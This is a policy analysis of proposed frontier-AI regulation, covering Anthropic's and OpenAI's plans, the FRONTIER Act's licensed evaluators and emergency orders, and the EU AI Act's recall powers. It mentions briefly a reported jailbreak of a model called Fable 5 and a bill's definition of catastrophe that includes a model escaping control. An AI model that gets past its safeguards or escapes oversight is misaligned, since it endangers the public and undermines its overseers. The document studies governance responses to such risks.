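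Such a rule protects developers from a hostile agency by shifting the pressure onto evaluators. Companies would have reason to look for a lenient evaluator, and Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Officials could also pressure evaluators, especially if the government licenses or funds them. The second and third violations also leave officials some discretion, because whether an evaluator was "sufficiently disinterested" or had "sufficient time" is a matter of judgement. An agency that disliked a clean finding could therefore challenge the evaluator instead of the model. Licences or written standards would settle most of those questions in advance, but Anthropic also considers case-by-case review of qualifications acceptable, which would restore much of the discretion.

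Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job, and perhaps replace private evaluators. But if the same agency both tested models and enforced the rules, its own opinion would serve as the evaluator's finding, and the finding would no longer limit its discretion. Congress could keep that limit only by splitting the regulator into one body that tests models and another that decides whether to delay or block them, each with its own head.

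**Equal treatment with quick judicial review.** The agency would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and developers could challenge a remedy in an expedited court process. If this rule had applied in June, and GPT-5.5 really could have done what Fable 5 did for Amazon, officials would have had to restrict both models or neither. The rule would make it harder for officials to act on a grudge against one company, but a false alarm would do more harm because it could take away several companies' products at once. Officials who knew this might hesitate to act even when the danger was real.

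The rule also needs an agreed measure of equivalence, which does not exist for most of the four risks. Proof of unequal treatment would often be in a rival's unredacted files. Anthropic would let developers omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their public documents, so a company that suspected bias would need a court to order disclosure.

### From release to training

In his June essay, Amodei left open who should do the testing but said the power to block releases should cover only the framework's four risks. He warned that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, which could call for harsher rules, but he advised against writing those rules yet.

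By September, Amodei had decided that developers had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei leaves open who should do the testing, assigning it to "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

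However, the government could now block the training and internal use of a frontier model as well as its release. Internal use matters because a model can go wrong or be stolen before any customer sees it. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the industry, describes two of the principles together as close to a "license to train" and thinks this is the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

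The November plan also broadens the grounds for action. The strictest version of Anthropic's June plan let the agency act only on four listed violations, whereas the November test is an "unacceptable risk to the public", subject to "a well-defined administrative process". The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build later ones, and the agency could lengthen it substantially at its own discretion. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, so he may yet restore tighter limits on the agency. For now, it gives officials more discretion than the June plan did, over activity that outsiders can see less well. Millions of customers would notice if the agency halted a product, but perhaps only the company would know if it halted a training run, and nobody could then compare its treatment with a rival's.

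The choice of what to regulate also affects the risk of favouritism. According to Parekh, Amodei considered two methods in September: capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers caps. An inspector can measure computing power somewhat objectively, but has to judge whether safety has kept up. Caps would therefore probably be easier to apply even-handedly, though they would treat careful and careless developers alike.

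### OpenAI's test without a veto

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It would test the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

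This plan is weakest on safety when CAISI misses a deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the system would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She would prefer that a missed deadline trigger a time-limited extension. She also thinks that disclosure and later liability can discipline developers over most harms but not over catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo. However, the deadline protects well against favouritism by delay, because an official could not hurt a company by failing to act on its file. Khan's proposal would keep most of that protection if the statute allowed only one extension.

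Khan also makes the best practical case for public testing. Governments usually license private assessors because officials cannot do all the work themselves. She argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up than a private profession, and easier to keep independent because the companies would not be paying it. It could also work more closely with classified information about weapons. She concedes that the amount of testing could grow as model versions multiply, which might justify using both public and private testers. She identifies staffing as the main obstacle, because CAISI would have to hire from the companies it tests, at lower pay. OpenAI's plan does not mention rules on recusal or on later jobs in the industry.

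OpenAI would, however, have private assessors audit each large developer once a year. Assessors certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments, including of models that companies use internally.

In July, a week after the public launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that officials were testing models before their own framework was complete. He asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach" and again wanted CAISI at the centre of testing. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, but Parekh points out that they did not mention a role for government or any enforcement.

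The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If state law survives, a federal official cannot fully exempt a favoured company, because California or New York can still act against it, but a disfavoured company must then satisfy several governments.

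### Testing by the Energy Department

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up its testing programme. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. It would also face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over materials on request, possibly including a model's code, weights and training data (PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

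The penalties apply to developers that refuse the test. A developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still release the model, so the bill would make companies disclose information but would not let officials block a release on safety grounds. The department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight each year. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) therefore describes the bill as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become active regulation, and adds that it provides no new funding.

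The bill offers little protection against favouritism. Companies must supply material on request, so officials could demand weights and training data from a company that has criticised them and accept a summary from an ally. Such selective demands are easier to justify because the bill's aims extend beyond preventing catastrophe. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), lists civil liberties and labour protections alongside national security.

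LegisLetter records no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless its sponsors introduce it again. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats, who will then hold the majority, are preparing comprehensive AI legislation.

### The European Union's recall power

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may also ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict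 the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can back its requests under the article with fines, which the law firm WSGR puts at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can order a model off the European market after release, which works if the model runs on company servers but works poorly if people have already downloaded the weights.

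The article's only condition for restricting or recalling a model is the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate". By contrast, the Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. European courts would presumably require a recall to be proportionate, but the text still gives officials far more latitude than the four violations Anthropic lists.

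The provider's protection is mostly procedural. Article 94 of the Act gives it the rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the measure, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply in June and received no technical finding, so European law would have given it much more formal protection. But officials who believed they faced an emergency could have used the urgency exception.

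A provider may also be able to settle. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission says it prefers to start with less formal compliance talks. Settlement is quick and avoids the damage of a recall, but it has some of the same problems as the GPT-5.6 talks in Washington. Two companies may get different terms for similar models, and outsiders can compare the terms only if the Commission publishes enough detail.

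### The charge that incumbents profit

Critics on the right and the left suspect AI companies of building a barrier against competitors, because the companies that would face these rules also drafted two of the plans. In July, David Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He was talking about attempts to brand Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft, but his objection to licensing is similar. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly".

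Critics on the left accept the need for regulation but object to who is proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that by December Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

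Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. His answer to Sacks's question is in effect that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, so a company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed a little anyway. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Sacks is right that a company can act without permission, but Anthropic's example suggests that one company acting alone may achieve little.

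The incumbents have a decent defence on direct costs. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies, so the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. OpenAI promises to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law", though its plan sets no figures. Khan replies that audits and evaluations still act as a "tollbooth" when a startup tries to enter the top tier. That is a fair objection, but under Anthropic's thresholds a company would face these costs only once it was large enough to pay them.

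The design of the tests is a better reason for suspicion. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for a danger defines what counts as dangerous. The fourth violation in Anthropic's proposal also counts a model's active safeguards in its favour. A company that releases its model's weights cannot filter requests or close accounts, so an equally capable open model would fail more easily. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also help Anthropic and OpenAI against open competitors. A public regulator would need its own scientists to judge how much of the difference in treatment the risk justifies.

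Karpf's other objection supports giving government more power. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank examiners are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. If he is right, distrust of the incumbent companies is a reason to let an agency impose serious penalties and to keep those companies from writing its tests.

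### Whether any gate would become political

Londoño, at the Cato Institute, expects any licensing agency to become politicised. OpenAI's plan avoids this problem in theory because it requires no approval before release. Khan sees a legitimate liberal value in preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release, although this also removes the only means of stopping a release outright.

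The events of June and July make that protection look weaker. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 even though officials had no legal order against it. OpenAI's plan would also give officials new leverage. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a slow or hostile evaluator could cost a company its government sales even if the public release went ahead. OpenAI also suggests that CAISI's director report to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June directive, or to another senior cabinet member. A company that received a damaging CAISI report would have no formal ban to appeal against.

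Anthropic responds with its safeguards, and Amodei's November essay adds a defined process that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to delay or block releases because he thinks trusting companies to weigh public risks is worse.

In the June case, an agency bound by all three safeguards could not have acted on Amazon's report alone. It would have needed an adverse finding from an evaluator, or one of the other violations, and then a lawsuit or a short provisional order. It would also have had to explain why GPT-5.5 deserved different treatment. Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale. That would have been the right result if the officials' fears were exaggerated, but if the jailbreak was as dangerous as they believed, the public would have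 been exposed while the agency waited for an evaluator to agree.

These safeguards would bind only the new agency. Anthropic's list does not make the new procedure the government's only way to block a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so an official who could not satisfy the evaluator or the judge might go back to export controls. The framework also does not name the agency, and it leaves open who would appoint its head and whether the president could dismiss that person for refusing to act.

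## Proposals for licensed private evaluators

The idea of private evaluators, which Amodei would accept as an alternative to an agency, predates his essays. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and agencies know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to elected officials. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. Companies choose which regulator to use, and the regulator decides its own methods. The government inspects the regulators and can revoke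 the licence of one whose clients miss the target.

Competition between private regulators should then favour methods that reach the outcome at lower cost. But it could just as easily favour leniency, because AI companies choose their own regulator, and only the threat of losing the licence prevents that. The scheme therefore depends on the government being able to measure results. It can do this for car safety because crashes are common enough to count. Pandemics started with a model's help would be too rare to measure this way, so a private regulator with worthless methods could keep a perfect record for years.

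### From a voluntary certificate to a compulsory evaluator

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to put the idea into law. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill had not become law by mid-2026.

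Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for a voluntary test window, suggested a similar bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit the developers that opted in. A developer that opted in could not be sued when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

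Both schemes reward developers for joining, partly by making it harder for people harmed by their models to win compensation. The federal bills of 2026 would instead require the biggest developers to hire an evaluator, without giving them legal protection in return.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first of these bills, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on 4 June. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of licensing evaluators. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed passing it as written because it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. He also pointed out that CAISI might not be able to penalise a developer for ignoring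 its auditor's advice, though it could do so for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The July text makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing but provides no money for the work. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation.

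### Which developers must hire an evaluator

The FRONTIER Act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but larger companies have more duties. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, has to hire a licensed evaluator. Probably about five companies meet those thresholds.

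A company has to meet both financial tests to count as very large. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could spend $10 billion on frontier models without needing a licensed evaluator, whereas under Anthropic's framework high spending alone would be enough for it to be covered. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, which is the trend, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

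The duty would also take a while to begin. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing developers then have a year to comply, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses an evaluator that can take on a client. That first licence has no deadline, so an Under Secretary could suspend the whole system by approving nobody, without repealing anything. Bullock raised a similar concern about the June draft, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally seemed sceptical of AI safety worries.

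### Winning and losing a licence

An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests and benchmarks, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, how its methods would keep up with new models, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate. The bill follows Hadfield and Clark most closely here, since the evaluators propose the methods and the government judges them.

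The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate,
- the evaluator has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work,
- a change has compromised its independence from the industry,
- models it verified do not meet the bill's safety standard,
- its methods have become obsolete, or
- it has failed to comply with its duties under Section 5, which governs assessments.

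Under an exception to the fourth ground, an evaluator keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a good reason to report weaknesses in writing, though some will probably pad their reports with recommendations to be safe.

The sixth ground leaves room for political favouritism. It has no exception for minor breaches, so, read literally, it would require an evaluator to lose its licence for missing a seven-day deadline. Evaluators will miss deadlines, and an official could enforce the rule only against those whose findings did not suit the administration. The Under Secretary would set up expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but the bill does not make their advice binding. General administrative law reduces the risk somewhat, because it would normally give the evaluator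 notice and a chance to correct the problem before revocation.

### The assessment cycle

A very large developer must give its evaluator timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the work reasonably requires. The developer may impose narrowly drawn security and confidentiality rules, but the evaluator must describe in its report any material limit on its access. The work covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

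The evaluator decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report starts a short exchange:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The evaluator sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the evaluator what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough |
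| By day 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

Because the report goes to both at once, a developer cannot suppress a finding once the evaluator has finalised it. However, the developer has to publish only the original report. The evaluator's later opinion on the developer's response goes to the Under Secretary, and the bill exempts assessment papers from the Freedom of Information Act. Readers could therefore learn that an evaluator had found a serious weakness without learning whether it thought the developer had dealt with it.

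Between regular reports, an evaluator that decides an earlier clean finding no longer holds must file a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, to see whether the developer has made the fixes, or to follow a significant change in risk. This power could have been useful in June, when officials had Amazon's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak and Anthropic's denial but no outside body to ask. But it is open to abuse, because the bill doesn't limit how many extra assessments one company must undergo.

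### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The evaluator must judge whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

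In its simplest form, with one possible catastrophe, a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of the catastrophe and H the harm it would do. The model therefore fails once p reaches B/H. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion of benefits and might help someone kill 100,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a round number near those US agencies use, H is $1 trillion and the break-even probability is 1 per cent. An evaluator who put the risk at 0.1 per cent would pass the model, and one who put it at 5 per cent would fail it. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out which is right, so competent evaluators could easily disagree by that much.

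The formula also has odd results. If the same model brought $200 billion of benefits, it would pass with any risk of mass death below 20 per cent. A developer could also refuse a cheap safeguard that halved the risk, as long as the benefits were large enough. The definition counts the model's total benefits, although a release adds only the improvement on models already available. The developer will usually have the best information about those benefits and an incentive to be optimistic about them.

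There is a case for weighing benefits, because holding back a useful model does harm and a standard that mentions only risk leaves officials to make the trade-off without saying so. Section 3 calls for minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could also turn the formula into rules that are easier to check. For example, a model's safeguards might have to withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts. Evaluators would probably spend most of their time checking rules like this and very little estimating p.

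Until such rules exist, the standard leaves much to the judgement of the Under Secretary, who has to apply it when granting a licence and again when deciding whether an evaluator's verified models have failed. Neither a catastrophe nor a year without one would prove whether the evaluator was right to pass a model, since a 1 per cent risk sometimes comes true and a higher risk may not. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to judge private regulators by results, but under this standard officials would mostly have to judge them by their methods, which makes it harder to tell a fair revocation from a political one.

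### What the evaluator cannot do

The evaluator cannot veto a release. Under the July text, each large developer writes its own framework, including its risk thresholds and how it decides whether to deploy a model. It must then publish a report on the model before or at release. No one outside the company has to judge the model first, which is the gap Sexton found in both bills. A model could be released and replaced between two of the evaluator's regular reports.

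The evaluator also cannot make the developer take its advice. A developer that fails to hire an evaluator, denies it access or misses a required reply faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but there is no listed penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. The Under Secretary has to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could close this gap, but the rules might not survive a lawsuit. Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language, and wanted Congress to state the penalty in the statute. A fix does become legally binding if the developer adds it to its published framework, but the developer can choose not to.

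An evaluator's strongest power is to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. The evaluator must make the referral within 72 hours of determining that the risk is imminent, but a hesitant evaluator could keep investigating for weeks after the first worrying test result before making that determination.

The Secretary may decline to act on a referral and may also act without one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model that its evaluator had just passed, which an agency bound by Anthropic's rule of limited discretion could not do. If the developer went to court, the evaluator's report would count against the government, but this protection would come only after the model had gone offline.

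### Immunity from suit

The FRONTIER Act protects evaluators from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 and Ball's plan would have protected developers. If a catastrophe happens, nobody can sue a licensed evaluator that assessed the model, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The victim has to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that followed the bill and the department's rules and recommendations has not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law.

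The immunity has a sensible purpose, since a single AI catastrophe could bankrupt any auditing firm, and without some protection few qualified bodies would take the work or find insurance. But the exception is very narrow. If an evaluator knowingly passed a dangerous model and the model destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the evaluator. Bullock thinks that under a weak auditing law, only the fear of lawsuits stops developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. Under the July text, developers would still have that fear, but their evaluators would mostly be protected from lawsuits and would be deterred mainly by the risk of losing their licence.

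### CAISI or private evaluators

Sexton compares CAISI with private evaluators and does not choose between them. He argues that CAISI would have a familiar role and fewer obstacles to using classified information, and it is in the same department as the export control bureau. Its disadvantages are that government is slow and that power would be concentrated in the executive branch, where the White House can interfere. Private evaluators might be faster, and their findings could be somewhat more independent of the White House. But they would find it harder to obtain classified information, and the companies they assess would pay them.

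Supporters of private evaluators mostly cite speed. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says independent evaluators make the system adaptive in a way that fixed rules cannot be. Andrew Freedman of the advocacy group Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Fathom has promoted this model for some time, and in its own statement (2026) it welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification.

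Supporters are right that an evaluator can change its tests faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. But the Under Secretary still has to decide whether each applicant's methods are adequate, and later whether they have become obsolete, which takes much of the expertise that the government is said to lack. Checking someone else's tests takes fewer people than running them all, but the difference is smaller than supporters imply, and the bill's lack of funding would quickly cancel it out.

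Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes perhaps the better argument in the same collection. He says outside evaluation would quickly build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles" and show how laboratories use their models internally. Private bodies can also pay higher salaries than CAISI can. An evaluator that has worked inside a company for two years should understand a sudden jailbreak report much better than an official hearing about it for the first time.

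The claim about distance from the White House is only partly true. Evaluators would produce the technical findings, and an official who wanted to exaggerate a danger would have to contradict those findings in writing. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, the Under Secretary licenses the evaluators, and the Secretary alone decides on an emergency order. Officials could use the licence to put political pressure on an evaluator without mentioning a particular model. A CAISI scientist would face the same pressure more directly, so private evaluators are a modest improvement.

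### Who pays, and who chooses

The usual objection to private evaluators is that they will want to please the companies that hire them. Illinois's new auditing law has developers pay their auditors, and Bullock expects that, by default, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He blames the state's limited capacity to regulate more than the idea of private auditing, and thinks federal licensing rules could prevent the problem.

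The July text leaves most of that to the rules. For the yearly compliance audit, it bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Section 5 does not repeat those bans for the licensed evaluator, whose work matters more. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest requirements, which could include them. Section 5 also does not set how long an evaluator serves or stop a developer from replacing one after a bad report.

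The small size of the market makes the problem worse. If three evaluators share five clients, each has one or two, and losing a client could cost a firm half or more of its income from this work. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can risk displeasing one of them. The small market also weakens the argument from competition, since neither evaluators nor clients have many alternatives.

The bill's best safeguard against evaluator shopping is the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments. These can be used to reproduce findings, and the bill doesn't require the developer's chosen evaluator to do them. If evaluators expected a rival to recheck some of their reports, writing a lenient one would be riskier. Congress could go further and have the government assign evaluators, as Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases, or collect a fee from developers and pay the evaluators itself.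 Assignment would take the choice away from developers but give officials more influence, because an administration could send the harshest evaluator to a company it disliked. Random assignment would avoid both evaluator shopping and political targeting, if there were enough evaluators.

There may not be enough qualified evaluators. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, but many of the people who understand frontier models work in that industry or used to. Few applicants would meet a strict standard of independence, while a loose one would admit people who expect to return to the companies they assess. The bill allows licensed evaluators to subcontract specialist work, which would help small bodies, but subcontractors must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of evaluators, their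 capacity and their independence, so Congress would at least learn if the market was failing.

Some critics are less concerned with the evaluators than with the rules around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel directly affects evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them what is missing from the records. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. The July bill only partly meets these requests. Congress supplies the cost-benefit formula and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, but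 each developer still writes its own risk thresholds and each evaluator proposes its own benchmarks.

### Where the bills stand

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, the same day. Its sponsors had turned the plan into a discussion draft by early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act.

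*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Trahan has dropped the part of the July bill that drew the most opposition. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a release, which adds the judgment that Sexton found missing. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

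None of them is likely to pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which should help Trahan more than Obernolte. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, acting without a statute, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Developers will therefore choose their auditors before Congress has set any licensing standard, and Congress may later have to decide whether auditors already working inside the companies count as independent.

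## Emergency orders and their safeguards: the FRONTIER Act step by step

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A licensed evaluator could warn the government about a dangerous model but could not take it off the market.

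The power covers every developer under the bill, including companies too small to need a licensed evaluator. Those companies would have no evaluator to refer their models to the Secretary, who would have to learn of a danger from an incident report, an intelligence agency or a rival.

### What the Secretary must find

The Secretary has to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, the risk must be present or impending, even if the disaster itself is not. A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so a model on sale today that carries such a risk already meets the definition. Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could use an emergency procedure against a danger that officials had known about for months. One reason for loose wording is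 that nobody can say when a model's help will lead to a pandemic. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but only once a case reached it.

Unlike the evaluator, the Secretary doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits, so a very useful model could pass the evaluator's test and still qualify for suspension.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook in its defence, but apparently not a rival's chatbot. That would have mattered in June, when Anthropic said that eight other models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. At least in a case about weapons, the developer could argue that the weapons clause does not apply, because it covers only assistance "that is not publicly available" and help from a rival's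 public model arguably is available.

The Secretary may limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access, or to versions of the model without specified safeguards. This could let hospitals or security teams that depend on the model keep using it. It would also let the Secretary choose which customers keep their access, and the bill has no criteria for that choice. The bill also does not require the Secretary to start with the mildest restriction that would work, although the Secretary must later lift any part of an order that the risk does not justify.

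### From service to expiry

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | 4 March | The Secretary's deadline for sending it to Congress |
| 10 | 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing |
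| 40 | 10 April | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the application |
| 45 | 15 April | The provisional order ends and a final order replaces it |
| 135 | 14 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, with no technical assessment. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to reply and fix the problem. If the danger seems too urgent for that, the Secretary can act first, explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order must include a timeline for compliance, but the bill sets no minimum, so the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June would still be lawful.

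A developer can shorten this stage by applying early. The Secretary has 30 days from receiving the application to decide it, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, or on day 45 if that comes sooner. If the developer applies on day *a* and the Secretary meets the deadline, the provisional order therefore ends no later than

min(45, *a* + 37)

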